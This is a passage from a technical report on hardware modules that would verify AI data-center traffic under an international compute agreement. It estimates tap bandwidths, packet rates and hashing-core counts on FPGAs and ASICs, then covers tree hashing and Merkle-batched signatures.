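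Memory is the innermost position for a tap and the most revealing, because the model's weights and most intermediate results pass through it. It is also the hardest to reach, because manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the accelerator and join them with very short wires that nobody can attach a device to afterwards. A tap there would still miss data that stays on the accelerator chip. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, describes 384 megabytes of storage on the TPU 8i chip, meant to hold a model's active working set and reduce memory accesses.

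Baker and colleagues see server-level taps as the easier choice because network cards and switches have more open specifications, come as separate parts, and carry around 100 GB/s instead of terabytes per second. Even at that rate, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the module has to hash or sample the data as it passes. If the accelerators encrypt the traffic between them, later checks also need the Prover's keys, which Baker and colleagues would confine to chips under the Prover's supervision.

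### The north-south estimate of 40 GB/s

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the outgoing traffic of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, the type of accelerator NVIDIA and AMD make. They assume that every GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that the operator sends each token to the customer separately, in a standard wrapper of about 200 bytes:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s, or 320 Gb/s

Text output averages 3.2 megabits per second (Mb/s) per GPU. A server-level tap at 100 GB/s, or 800 Gb/s, would have to handle 250,000 times that. If eight GPUs share the tap, their combined text output is 25.6 Mb/s, and the tap would still have to handle about 31,000 times as much.

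The token rate is based on a figure reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 14,800 tokens per second from a server with eight H800 GPUs, or 1,850 per GPU. The wrapper makes up nearly all the data, because it takes 1,600 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes only 18. Cankaya and colleagues chose this format as a worst case and suggest that operators could pack at least ten tokens into each message.

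The estimate leaves out one thing that pushes the rate up even for plain text. Every packet also carries network headers, and Ethernet requires a gap between packets. With ordinary headers this adds 78 bytes to each 200-byte message:

200 million packets per second × 278 bytes × 8 = 445 Gb/s

The stream therefore needs five 100 Gb/s links and does not fit on a single 400 Gb/s link, although 320 Gb/s would. With ten tokens per message, at about four bytes for each extra token, the total falls to roughly 50 Gb/s, which fits on one 100 Gb/s link. The message format changes the required bandwidth by a factor of nine, and the parties could agree on the format in a technical annex without buying any hardware.

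Newer accelerators, by contrast, raise the traffic estimate. In a benchmark that NVIDIA cites, Rubin achieved ten times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, and the estimate of 2,000 tokens is for chips one generation older than that. The multiplier per GPU is uncertain because the benchmark measured throughput per megawatt. At ten times the tokens per GPU, the worst-case format would produce about 4.5 Tb/s on the wire.

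Incoming text adds little traffic compared with outgoing messages. NVIDIA's comparison of Rubin with its predecessor uses 32,000 tokens of input for 8,000 of output. At four bytes per token, that is 16 bytes of input for every 200-byte outgoing message. Software agents that resend a long history at each step could raise this ratio a great deal, and images and video could raise it further. A one-megabyte picture is as large as 5,000 of these outgoing messages.

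### Traffic other than answers

The weakest assumption is that the north-south link carries only requests and answers. According to Siman-Tov and Singh, the north-south network in Google's design also connects accelerators to storage and joins several sites for very large training runs. The traffic the module must keep up with therefore depends on what lies inside the monitored perimeter.

Storage is the simpler case. Gupta and Mugazambi mention training datasets of 100 petabytes. If the storage is outside the perimeter, bringing in one such dataset at 40 GB/s takes 29 days, so an operator would want a much faster link. If the storage is inside, the data still has to cross the perimeter once, but it can cross slowly and in advance.

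Model weights are a smaller source of traffic. A one-terabyte model takes 25 seconds to cross a 40 GB/s link that carries no other traffic. Operators load new models only occasionally, and one copy can serve the whole building.

Training across several sites generates much more traffic than inference. For example, if a model has a trillion parameters and its gradients use two bytes each, two sites would have to exchange about two terabytes in each direction at every step. With a step every ten seconds, this comes to 200 GB/s each way, five times the inference estimate. Exchanging gradients less often would reduce this rate.

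This suggests that an agreement could set the rate instead of only measuring it. The required rate can be small, as in the group of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart propose, which has fast links inside and a slow one to the outside. At 3.2 Mb/s per GPU plus headers, the text output of 128 GPUs is about 0.57 Gb/s, which fits on an ordinary 1 Gb/s link. The two-terabyte gradient exchange would take about four and a half hours on that link. The restriction would also slow the operator's model changes, since loading one terabyte would take over two hours unless the rules allowed a faster connection for that purpose.

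### Packets per second

For each packet, whatever its size, the module must find the headers, look up the connection and decide which hash the contents belong to. Short packets therefore create more of this work than long ones at the same bit rate.

The shortest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes. Ethernet adds 8 bytes before each frame and a gap equal to at least 12 bytes after it, so the frame occupies the link for 84 bytes, or 672 bits:

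time per packet = 672 bits ÷ 100 Gb/s = 6.72 nanoseconds

That allows 149 million packets per second on a 100 Gb/s link and 595 million on a 400 Gb/s link. Cankaya and colleagues say a device must process at least millions of packets per second for one 100 Gb/s link. That is about right for full-size packets, of which such a link carries 8 million per second, but too low for the shortest packets, which can arrive nearly twenty times as often.

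With an FPGA clock of 300 MHz, a round number for illustration, the time between packets is:

| Packet | Bytes on the link | Clock cycles at 100 Gb/s | Clock cycles at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest frame | 84 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| One wrapped token | 278 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Full-size frame | 1,538 | 37 | 9.2 |

This budget limits how often a new packet can enter the pipeline, but each packet can stay there longer. With 2.0 cycles per packet, the logic can take packets one at a time, but with 0.5 it has to accept two in the same cycle, which requires duplicate header logic and a connection table that can handle two lookups at once. Measurements by Wong and colleagues showed that extra memory ports use a lot of FPGA resources. An ASIC at 1 GHz would have 1.7 cycles per packet at 400 Gb/s and could avoid the duplication. Four separate 100 Gb/s links are also easier to handle than one 400 Gb/s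 link because each can have its own simple pipeline, although the pipelines still have to share or divide the connection table.

The table could be larger than the designers expect. Cankaya and colleagues cite an earlier device that tracked 200,000 connections and consider this more than enough. At about 200 bytes each, these take 40 megabytes. But they also assume that a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce each token, so a cluster producing 200 million tokens per second would have to write about six million answers at the same time. If every answer had its own connection, the table would need 1.2 gigabytes. The gateway in front of the module may combine many answers into one connection, so the number of connections could be far lower, but someone has to specify it before choosing the memory. Cankaya and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many devices, perhaps one per group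 of accelerators, which would also divide the table.

A verification module can't assume average traffic, as a commercial device reasonably can, because the Prover controls the traffic. Ordinary traffic contains few of the shortest packets, but the Prover could send a flood of them to make the module miss some. A module in the path of the traffic can tell the sender to pause, but one that receives a copy through an optical splitter must either handle the worst case or report that it missed something. The parties could also forbid floods of short packets and treat any loss of records as a violation.

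### The input-output ceiling

All this data has to enter the chip through its transceivers, each of which has one receiver and one transmitter. Transceivers are hard blocks, so an FPGA has a fixed number of them, and spare logic cannot be used to build more.

Cankaya and colleagues used AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P for their cost estimate. This FPGA has 32 transceivers that run at up to about 32 Gb/s and 44 that run at up to about 16 Gb/s. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link normally uses four of the faster transceivers, at 25 Gb/s each. AMD's Versal Premium VP1802, a much larger networking FPGA, has 140 fast transceivers that run at up to 58 Gb/s, or can be used as 70 at up to 112 Gb/s. Either arrangement carries about 7 Tb/s in each direction after encoding overhead.

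To watch both directions of a link, the number of transceivers is:

transceivers = 2 × rate each way ÷ rate per transceiver

The factor of two applies to both ways of tapping. A module in the path needs one set of transceivers facing the data center and another facing outward. A module on optical splitters needs one set of receivers for each direction, and its transmitters stay idle.

By this formula, the worst-case text output on five 100 Gb/s links needs 40 of the KU15P's faster transceivers, but the chip has only 32. Hashing that output takes only a small part of the chip's logic. At about 160 LUTs per Gb/s, calculated from Cankaya and colleagues' figures, hashing would use a quarter of the LUTs even with all 32 fast receivers full. A device that only hashes outgoing traffic from a splitter needs 20 transceivers, so it fits on the KU15P. On the VP1802, the same five links use 10 of the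 70 transceivers, even with the module in the path.

If the module sits at the network cards, one Rubin needs 32 of the VP1802's transceivers, so a single FPGA can serve two Rubins. A cluster of 100,000 Rubins would need 50,000 FPGAs, compared with one or a few at the boundary. One AMD MI455X needs 48 transceivers, which leaves too few on the FPGA for a second MI455X. Google's TPU 8t needs only 8, and one FPGA could serve eight of these chips.

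The newest 800 Gb/s connections send 200 Gb/s over each lane, which a transceiver limited to 112 Gb/s can't receive. A module at this position would need a converter chip on every link, or the operator would have to run the links in a slower mode.

The accelerator links exceed the ceiling. Both directions of one Rubin's NVLink would need 240 transceivers, or 3.4 VP1802s. Hashing the same traffic would need about 3.8 million LUTs, or 1.15 of those chips, so the transceivers run out first. Just copying Rubin's memory traffic would take 1,536 transceivers, spread over 22 FPGAs, even if there were a way to bring the signals out of the package. The LUT estimate covers only hashing. A module that also rewrites headers and tracks connections uses more logic, and at high packet rates the logic could run out before the transceivers.

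The ratios of 35 and 119 exclude input and output circuits, so they do not apply to this limit. An ASIC has an advantage here because its designers can choose the number and speed of its transceivers. Tom's Hardware put the capacity of one tray of NVLink switch chips at 28.8 TB/s, before NVIDIA's reduction. Moving that much data would take about 17 VP1802s. This nearly settles the choice in favor of an ASIC for a module on the accelerator links, whereas either chip can handle the traffic at the north-south boundary.

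### Required rates by tap position

The packet rates below are for one direction of Ethernet traffic and assume the shortest frames. They do not apply to accelerator links or memory, which use other formats. The transceiver counts assume 100 Gb/s per transceiver and cover both directions of traffic, except for memory, where one set of receivers copies both reads and writes.

| Tap position | Rate each way | Packets per second, millions | Transceivers |
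|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 128 GPUs, text only, capped link | 1 Gb/s | 1.5 | 2 |
| One north-south link | 100 Gb/s | 149 | 2 |
| One fast north-south link, or one TPU 8t's network connection | 400 Gb/s | 595 | 8 |
| All text from 100,000 GPUs, on five links | 500 Gb/s | 744 | 10 |
| The same with ten times the tokens, on 45 links | 4.5 Tb/s | 6,700 | 90 |
| Network cards of one Rubin | 1.6 Tb/s | 2,380 | 32 |
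| Network cards of one MI455X | 2.4 Tb/s | 3,570 | 48 |
| Accelerator links of one Ironwood | 4.8 Tb/s | – | 96 |
| Accelerator links of one Rubin | 12 Tb/s | – | 240 |
| Memory of one Rubin | 154 Tb/s in total | – | 1,536 |

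## Hashing at line rate

The number of hashing cores a link needs depends on how much data a core takes in at a time and how soon it can take in more, both of which depend largely on the hash function. SHA3-256 and SHA-256 are both US standards that produce a 256-bit hash, but a SHA3-256 core is several times faster on the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues use SHA3-256 to size the hardware and SHA-256 to estimate storage, so their figures need checking for each function.

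### How SHA-3 and SHA-256 take in a message

NIST, the US standards agency, chose SHA-3 through a public competition. The winning design was called Keccak, and most hardware studies still use that name. NIST invited comments on how efficient the candidates were in hardware, so several research groups built all of them, which is why there is good data on hashing cores.

*Microarchitecture Design and Benchmarking of Custom SHA-3 Instruction for RISC-V* (Bolat, Sezer and colleagues, 2025) describes how SHA-3 processes a message. SHA-3 first pads the message to a whole number of blocks, each 1,088 bits (136 bytes) long for SHA3-256. Its working memory, called the state, holds 1,600 bits in a five-by-five grid of 64-bit words. SHA-3 combines the first block with part of the state by exclusive-OR, then scrambles the whole state in 24 rounds. It combines each remaining block with the state in the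 same way, scrambling after each one. The SHA3-256 hash is the first 256 bits of the final state.

Each round has five steps. The first mixes every bit with the parity of two nearby columns of the grid. The second rotates the bits within each word, and the third moves the words to new positions. The fourth combines each bit with two neighbours using an AND gate, and the fifth XORs in a constant that changes each round. In hardware, the second and third steps need only wires. No step uses addition, so no carry has to travel along a word, and a signal passes through only a few gates per round.

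SHA-256 takes in 512 bits at a time and mixes them into a 256-bit state over 64 rounds. Each round adds several 32-bit numbers, and the carries lengthen the signal path. SHA-256 also takes in less than half as much data per block as SHA3-256 and needs more than twice as many rounds.

### Throughput of one core

A typical core contains the logic for one round and sends the state through it once per clock cycle. For a long message, its speed is:

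throughput per core = block size × clock rate ÷ cycles per block

At a clock rate of 300 MHz this gives:

SHA3-256: 1,088 bits × 300 MHz ÷ 24 = 13.6 Gb/s

SHA-256: 512 bits × 300 MHz ÷ 65 = 2.4 Gb/s

The SHA-256 core in *Lessons Learned from Designing a 65 nm ASIC* (Gürkaynak, Gaj and colleagues) took 65 cycles per block, one more than the number of rounds. Other cores take 67 or 68.

The core counts below assume a clock rate of 300 MHz, which is reasonable given published results for Keccak on an older FPGA family, the 65 nm Virtex-5. *Fair and Consistent Hardware Evaluation of Fourteen Round Two SHA-3 Candidates* reports 205 MHz. *Comparing Hardware Performance of Fourteen Round Two SHA-3 Candidates Using FPGAs* reports 10.8 Gb/s, which implies a clock rate of about 240 MHz. The KU15P is a 16 nm chip and should be faster. At 240 MHz, the core counts would rise by a quarter.

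SHA-3 cores are larger than SHA-256 cores, but they deliver more throughput per unit of area. Across seven FPGA families, Homsirikamol and colleagues found that Keccak had on average 7.2 times the throughput of SHA-256 and took 3.8 times the area. Knežević and colleagues' Keccak core used 4,806 LUTs, and their SHA-256 core used 2,045.

The formula holds only if the next block is ready when the core needs it. Knežević and colleagues fed their core through a 16-bit bus that needed three cycles per word, and loading a block took 192 cycles while hashing it took 24. Throughput fell from 8.7 Gb/s to less than 1 Gb/s. A module avoids this with a wider bus and a register that collects the next block while the core works on the current one. A 64-bit bus delivers 1,088 bits in 17 cycles, which is fast enough. In all three studies, circuits or software outside the core did the padding. A module has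 to pad in hardware because packets vary in length, so its cores will need somewhat more logic than the published ones.

### Checking the twelve-core estimate

Cankaya and colleagues put a SHA3-256 core at about 34 Gb/s and 5,500 LUTs on a Virtex-7, which is two generations older than the KU15P. Twelve of them would handle 408 Gb/s and take 66,000 of the KU15P's 522,720 LUTs, or 13%. Solving the throughput formula for the clock rate gives:

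34 Gb/s × 24 ÷ 1,088 bits = 750 MHz

An FPGA is very unlikely to reach that clock rate at one round per cycle. Gürkaynak and colleagues' fixed-function core, derived from FPGA code, was designed for 599 MHz and ran at 697 MHz on the one chip they had tested.

A pipelined core could explain the figure. If a core has logic for two rounds, separated by registers, and works on two messages at once, it finishes a block every 12 cycles on average and needs only 375 MHz to reach 34 Gb/s. By a rough count, one round takes about 2,200 six-input LUTs: 320 for the column parities, 320 to combine them in pairs and 1,600 for the new state. Two rounds would leave about 1,000 of the 5,500 LUTs for taking in the message, which is tight but perhaps possible.

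Cankaya and colleagues give no reference for the 34 Gb/s, and its origin is unclear. The stated area, 1,375 slices of four LUTs each, is typical of a core with one round. Homsirikamol and colleagues needed 1,229 slices and Knežević and colleagues 1,433. The speed, however, is closer to that of an ASIC. Knežević and colleagues calculated 33.3 Gb/s for Keccak as an ASIC and 8.7 Gb/s on their FPGA.

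A mid-range FPGA can hash 400 Gb/s whether each core runs at 34 Gb/s or 13.6 Gb/s. At the lower rate, it needs thirty cores instead of twelve. These use 5,500 LUTs each, or 165,000 in total, which is 32% of the KU15P. The original estimate may be too low by a factor of 2.5.

### Short frames need more cores

Dividing a bit rate by 13.6 Gb/s gives the number of cores needed for long messages. Short messages need more because they waste part of their last block, and a core takes 24 cycles to process a block whether it holds 136 bytes of data or one.

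The worst-case text traffic consists of 200 million frames per second, each carrying one token in a 200-byte wrapper. If the module hashes every frame separately, each needs two SHA3-256 blocks, which have room for 271 bytes after padding. This takes 48 cycles:

200 million frames × 48 cycles ÷ 300 MHz = 32 cores

A count based only on the bit rate, 320 Gb/s, would have been 24 cores. The 32 cores would be busy all the time, so a real module needs a few more to clear any backlog. At Knežević and colleagues' core size, 32 cores take about 154,000 LUTs, or 29% of a KU15P. Hashing the ordinary network headers too would not change the count, because the frame would still fit into two blocks.

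By the same calculation, the twelve-core design is slightly too small for this traffic, though a thirteenth core would be enough to handle it. Even at 34 Gb/s per core, twelve cores process 375 million blocks per second, enough for 187.5 million frames.

With SHA-256, a 200-byte frame needs four blocks, since padding adds at least nine bytes and a block holds 64. At 65 cycles per block:

200 million frames × 260 cycles ÷ 300 MHz = 174 cores

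These would take about 356,000 LUTs, or 68% of the KU15P's total, not counting the module's other functions. The storage estimate is the same for both functions because their hashes are equally long. Unless the parties have another reason to prefer SHA-256, they should specify SHA3-256.

Hashing frames in groups reduces both the number of cores needed and the volume of hash output. In the example with 150 frames per hash, a group contains 30,000 bytes and takes 221 SHA3-256 blocks, compared with 300 for the same frames hashed separately, so the core count falls from 32 to 24. One hash per frame would send 51 Gb/s of hashes to the Verifier, or 200 petabytes a year. Grouping 150 frames per hash reduces this to about 0.34 Gb/s, or 1.3 petabytes a year. Packing ten tokens into each message reduces the core count further. There are then 20 million messages per second, each still two blocks long,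 and four cores can hash them separately.

### Core counts by tap position

The table below applies the formula to the tap positions from the previous section, for one direction of traffic at the full line rate and a 300 MHz clock. The LUT counts are based on Knežević and colleagues' Keccak core. The column for separate frames gives the worst case, in which the Prover chooses 136-byte frames. These are one byte too long for a single SHA3-256 block, which cuts a core's effective rate to 7.8 Gb/s of link capacity.

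| Tap position | Rate | SHA3-256 cores, long messages | LUTs for these | SHA3-256 cores, separate frames | SHA-256 cores, long messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped link for 128 GPUs | 1 Gb/s | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One north-south link | 100 Gb/s | 8 | 38,000 | 13 | 43 |
| One fast north-south link | 400 Gb/s | 30 | 144,000 | 52 | 170 |
| Five north-south links | 500 Gb/s | 37 | 178,000 | 65 | 212 |
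| Network cards of one Rubin | 1.6 Tb/s | 118 | 567,000 | 206 | 678 |
| Network cards of one MI455X | 2.4 Tb/s | 177 | 851,000 | 308 | 1,016 |
| Accelerator links of one Ironwood | 4.8 Tb/s | 353 | 1.7 million | – | 2,032 |
| Accelerator links of one Rubin | 12 Tb/s | 883 | 4.2 million | – | 5,079 |
| Memory of one Rubin | 154 Tb/s in total | 11,324 | 54 million | – | 65,170 |

An FPGA can easily hash traffic at the north-south boundary, but whether it can do so at the network cards depends on the protocol. A VP1802 has enough transceivers to monitor two Rubins' network traffic in both directions. With long messages, hashing that traffic takes about two-thirds of the chip's roughly 3.3 million LUTs. If the module hashes every frame separately and the Prover sends 136-byte frames, the module needs 821 cores and 3.9 million LUTs, more than the chip has. The parties would then have to hash frames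 in groups or use one FPGA per Rubin.

With the slower core, hashing both directions of one Rubin's accelerator links takes about 8.5 million LUTs, or 2.6 VP1802s, rather than the 1.15 needed with a 34 Gb/s core. Transceivers still determine the number of chips, since the links need 3.4 chips' worth of them, but the logic requirement is now much closer to that number than in the earlier comparison.

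### One long message and many short ones

All these counts assume that the work can be spread over many cores, but a single SHA-3 message can't be split this way because the core adds each block to the state left by the previous one.

If the Prover loads a one-terabyte model and the protocol requires one ordinary SHA3-256 hash of the whole file, hashing takes almost ten minutes at 13.6 Gb/s, however many cores the module has. Pipelining doesn't help either, because a single message fills only every other slot in the two-round core described above and gets 17 Gb/s instead of 34. Only a faster clock reduces the time, so the delay gap is the only gap between FPGA and ASIC that applies to this job.

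Separate messages, such as the hashing groups of the Secure Gateway Device, can go to different cores, so the gap that matters for them is the area gap multiplied by the delay gap. On a 100 Gb/s link full of one-token frames, a group of 150 arrives in 3.3 microseconds, and one core takes 17.7 microseconds to hash it. Six cores working in rotation can keep up if each has about 30 kilobytes of buffer for its group. Six are enough, rather than eight, because the headers and gaps between frames take up link time but are not hashed. The module could instead assign single frames to the cores in turn, so that every sixth frame belongs to the same group, and use much smaller buffers. Either rule works as long as both parties know it, because the Prover has to rebuild the same groups when the Verifier challenges a hash.

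### Tree hashing

In tree hashing, the module cuts the file into chunks, hashes each chunk on whichever core is free, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes. The resulting hash, called the root, depends on every bit of the file.

Splitting the one-terabyte model into one-megabyte chunks produces a million hashes, which form a 32-megabyte list. Thirty cores hash the chunks in about 20 seconds instead of ten minutes, and one core hashes the list in another 19 milliseconds. Doubling the cores would nearly halve the total time.

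The tree can have more levels. If the module combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains, a million chunks need 20 levels. The Prover can then prove that a chunk belongs to the file by sending the chunk and 20 hashes (640 bytes), without the rest of the file. This suits spot checks, and the module has to sign only the root.

A hash tree is as secure as the hash function it uses, provided the format marks chunks and lists of hashes differently. Otherwise, a file of two chunks would have the same root as a 64-byte file containing only those chunks' hashes. NIST has standardised a tree mode for SHA-3, called ParallelHash, that prevents this.

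Tree hashing needs extra control logic and memory. Homsirikamol and colleagues left tree modes out of their comparison because supporting them would have made the cores larger and slower. The agreement must also specify tree hashing from the start, because the root differs from the ordinary hash of the same file.

### The same hash as an FPGA and as an ASIC

The general measurements of the gap between FPGAs and ASICs included ciphers but no hash function. The SHA-3 competition provides some of the missing data, because several groups put the same Keccak code on both kinds of chip.

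Knežević and colleagues compared a 65 nm FPGA with a 90 nm ASIC. Keccak ran at 205 MHz on the FPGA, giving 8.7 Gb/s, and at 781 MHz on the ASIC, giving 33.3 Gb/s, or 3.8 times as fast. The ASIC was 2.8 times as fast for SHA-256, and between 2.2 and 4.6 times as fast across all fifteen functions they built. The FPGA had newer transistors, which makes the gap look smaller, but the ASIC results came from synthesis, the design step that selects the gates but does not yet place and wire them, which makes the gap look larger. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that synthesis results can differ from those of a finished layout by more than 50%, and that Keccak was affected more than any other SHA-3 candidate.

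The fairest comparison combines two studies. Gürkaynak and colleagues put twelve cores on a 65 nm ASIC, six of them from the George Mason University group that also produced Homsirikamol and colleagues' FPGA results. The group's Keccak core reached 27.2 Gb/s in the ASIC's final layout under worst-case conditions and 10.8 Gb/s on the 65 nm Virtex-5, a ratio of 2.5. A manufactured ASIC reached 31.6 Gb/s at room temperature and normal voltage, which raises the ratio to 2.9. The core's code may differ between the studies because the competition's rules for candidates changed in between. The ASIC also used a low-leakage process, which gives up some speed to save power, so a faster process could widen the gap.

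*Secure and Efficient Implementations of Cryptographic Primitives* (Guo, 2012) compares hash functions on a 65 nm FPGA and in a 130 nm ASIC layout. Guo deliberately chose unequal nodes because 65 nm was the most common choice for FPGAs in a survey of published hash hardware, while ASICs were mostly at 180 or 130 nm. Keccak ran at 155 MHz on the FPGA and 356 MHz as an ASIC, a ratio of 2.3. Across all the functions, the ASIC was on average 1.9 times faster.

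| Study | FPGA | ASIC | Keccak on FPGA | Keccak as ASIC | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knežević and colleagues | 65 nm | 90 nm, synthesis only | 8.7 Gb/s, 1,433 slices | 33.3 Gb/s, 50,700 gates | 3.8 |
| Homsirikamol and colleagues for the FPGA, Gürkaynak and colleagues for the ASIC | 65 nm | 65 nm, layout | 10.8 Gb/s, 1,229 slices | 27.2 Gb/s, 80,700 gates | 2.5 |
| Guo | 65 nm | 130 nm, layout | 6.6 Gb/s, 1,556 slices | 15.2 Gb/s, 40,700 gates | 2.3 |

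Gates here are gate equivalents, the ASIC's area divided by the area of one simple two-input gate. Knežević et al. and Guo used an earlier version of Keccak with 1,024-bit blocks, so their throughputs are about 6% lower than SHA3-256 would reach at the same clock rate.

At equal nodes, Keccak is 2.5 to 2.9 times slower on an FPGA than on an ASIC, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 times for the average circuit. A smaller slowdown is plausible for a function with short signal paths, but the difference is not large compared with the noise. Gürkaynak and colleagues had two nearly identical Keccak cores from different teams on the same chip, and one had 40% more throughput per gate for reasons they could not fully explain. Guo's FPGA version was about a quarter slower than that of Knežević and colleagues on the same FPGA family, probably partly because Guo used a slower speed grade.

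None of these studies measured the area gap. They give FPGA area in slices and ASIC area in gates, and the manufacturer keeps the silicon area of a slice secret. Homsirikamol and colleagues considered attempts to convert between the two mostly unsuccessful. Guo's Keccak figures come to 26 gates per slice, or about 6.5 gates for each six-input LUT, which contains 64 memory cells. That is consistent with a large area gap but doesn't give its size. Until somebody measures it, this report uses the general figure of 35 for circuits without hard blocks. With a speed ratio of 2.5, an FPGA would need 35 × 2.5, or about 88 times the silicon for the same throughput, which is less than the general figure of 119 but well within the range for ciphers.

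Guo also found that the FPGA used on average 29.6 times as much dynamic power as the ASIC for the same work. This is about twice the general ratio of 14, even though the FPGA was made on the newer process.

An ASIC made on an old process may be no faster than an FPGA. In *ASIC Implementations of Five SHA-3 Finalists*, Guo, Srivastav and colleagues measured 10.7 Gb/s for Keccak on a manufactured 130 nm chip, practically the same as the 10.8 Gb/s of the 65 nm FPGA. To keep the whole chip small, the designers had chosen a lower clock rate than the process allowed. Parties who trust only an old factory might get an ASIC of this kind, but its cores would still be tiny. The measured core took about 0.25 square millimetres, so the 38 cores needed for 400 Gb/s would fit into less than 10 square millimetres.

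### When the cores run out

If a module cannot hash everything, the parties should first consider changing the message format and how frames are grouped, which can greatly reduce the number of cores needed without weakening the evidence. Adding FPGAs also helps, because separate messages can go to separate chips. There are also four other technical options. The speeds below are for a 300 MHz clock.

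| Option | Speed gained | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tree hashing | A long message can use all cores | None, with a sound format |
| SHA-3 with 12 rounds | 27.2 Gb/s per core, twice as fast | Part of the safety margin |
| Keyed polynomial hash | 38 to 77 Gb/s per multiplier | Anyone with the key can forge data |
| Hard cipher engine | Set by the manufacturer; saves LUTs | Usually the same as for a polynomial hash, and the circuit is fixed at the factory |

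The simplest change is to reduce the number of rounds, since half the rounds take half the cycles. KangarooTwelve, from the designers of Keccak, uses 12 rounds and a tree with chunks of 8,192 bytes. Its basic version also takes in 1,344 bits per block, so a one-round core would reach 33.6 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues give nearly the same speed for SHA3-256, though this may be a coincidence. Fewer rounds leave a smaller margin against undiscovered attacks. This matters more for a treaty than for most uses, because the records may have to stay secure for years and the Prover may be a state with its own codebreakers. The two sides would also have to agree that 12 rounds are enough, whereas both can adopt a widely used standard without that discussion.

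A keyed polynomial hash is a different kind of function. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Low Level Disk Encryption Using FPGAs*, used two of them for encrypting disks. The message becomes a series of 128-bit blocks Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>m</sub>, which serve as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the hash is the value of this polynomial at a secret key τ:

hash = Y<sub>1</sub>τ<sup>m−1</sup> + Y<sub>2</sub>τ<sup>m−2</sup> + … + Y<sub>m−1</sub>τ + Y<sub>m</sub>

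The plus signs stand for exclusive-OR, and the multiplication works without carries, so an FPGA's hard multipliers are of little use. Evaluating the polynomial step by step takes m − 1 multiplications, about one per block. A multiplier that accepts new data every cycle handles up to 128 bits × 300 MHz, or 38.4 Gb/s. Each step needs the result of the one before, so designers split the blocks into several interleaved series to supply the multiplier with new data every cycle. The second function that Chakraborty and colleagues used, based on Bernstein-Rabin-Winograd polynomials, rearranges the sum so that one multiplication covers two blocks. For their 255-block messages, it needs 127 multiplications and seven squarings instead of 254 multiplications, which could raise the speed to about 77 Gb/s.

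Such a hash protects well against someone who does not know the key. Two different messages of 255 blocks have the same step-by-step hash for at most 254 of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. Someone who knows the key, however, can change the data without changing the hash, for example by adding any value d to the second-to-last block and dτ to the last one. The Prover therefore must not learn the key, but the Secure Gateway Device relies on the Prover recomputing the hashes, which requires the key. The hash can also reveal the data it is supposed to hide, because the hash of a single-block message is the block itself. A polynomial hash can protect data on its way between two devices that share a key, but it cannot replace SHA-3 as a commitment between parties who distrust each other.

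Some networking FPGAs contain hard engines that encrypt traffic with AES, usually in GCM mode. These engines are fast and use no LUTs. GCM also computes a tag that shows whether anyone has altered the data, but the tag is an encrypted polynomial hash, so it has the same weakness against anyone who holds the key.

A designer can also build an unkeyed hash from AES, which is fast enough even in ordinary logic. Chakraborty and colleagues' pipelined core delivers one 128-bit block per cycle after an initial delay of 11 cycles, which would be 38.4 Gb/s at 300 MHz. But the usual constructions use either the message or the previous result as a new key for every block, while engines designed for network traffic generally keep one key for a whole stream. When each key depends on the previous result, a pipeline also cannot work on successive blocks of the same message at once.

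AES's 128-bit output is also too short, because finding two inputs with the same hash takes about 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. A chip that made 200 trillion attempts per second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for Bitcoin-mining hardware, would need about a day. The Prover could then commit to one of two prepared messages and later show the other. A hard engine also lacks the FPGA's protection against targeted sabotage.

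## Signing the records

A module that hashes hundreds of gigabits per second may need to sign only once a second, because one signature can cover a 32-byte hash that depends on every record since the last signature. The parties can therefore choose how often the module signs, but it must hash as fast as the link carries data.

Some modules could work without signatures. In the Secure Gateway Device, the hashes reach the Verifier over a dedicated fibre, so the Verifier already knows where they come from. Signatures are necessary when the records pass through storage or networks that the Prover controls, or when a third party has to settle a dispute about them.

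### Batching records in a Merkle tree

The tree used to hash a large file in chunks, called a Merkle tree, also works for separate records. Its leaves are the hashes of the records. The module combines them in pairs, as before, and signs only the root.

If a batch has eight records with hashes H<sub>1</sub> to H<sub>8</sub> and the Verifier asks for record 3, the Prover sends the record and three hashes: H<sub>4</sub>, the combined hash of leaves 1 and 2, and the combined hash of leaves 5 to 8. The Verifier hashes the record to get H<sub>3</sub>, combines it with H<sub>4</sub>, combines the result with the hash for leaves 1 and 2, and then combines that with the hash for leaves 5 to 8. If the final hash equals the signed root, the record is the original. To substitute a different record, the Prover would have to find one that produces the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

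The worst-case text traffic, 200 million frames per second in groups of 150, produces 1.33 million hashes per second. A tree over one second of this traffic has 21 levels, so a proof contains 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. Building the tree takes another 1.33 million short hashes, which use about 11% of the capacity of one SHA3-256 core at 300 MHz. If the module hashed every frame separately, the tree would need 16 extra cores. The module can combine hashes as they arrive and keep at most one waiting hash per level, so it never has to store the whole tree.

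Batching also reduces what the Verifier has to store. The group hashes fill 1.3 petabytes a year, while one root and one signature per second fill about 105 gigabytes. The Prover keeps the leaves instead, and the agreement has to treat a missing leaf as a violation. The module should sign the batch number, the time and the number of records along with the root. Otherwise the Prover could drop a whole batch unnoticed, and the Verifier would not know which positions it can ask for.

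### Why the signature should resist quantum computers

Many devices sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public one. *Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026), which describes a low-cost signing device, reports that NIST plans to deprecate ECDSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. A module installed in the next few years could still be in service when these restrictions take effect.

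Quantum computers threaten signatures less than encrypted messages, which an enemy can record now and decrypt later. A quantum computer built in 2040 cannot change a root that the Verifier stored in 2030. But its owner could forge new records from any module still in use, and backdated records where nobody kept a copy of the root. In a treaty between leading powers, one of the parties may well be the first to own such a machine, and it might not disclose it.

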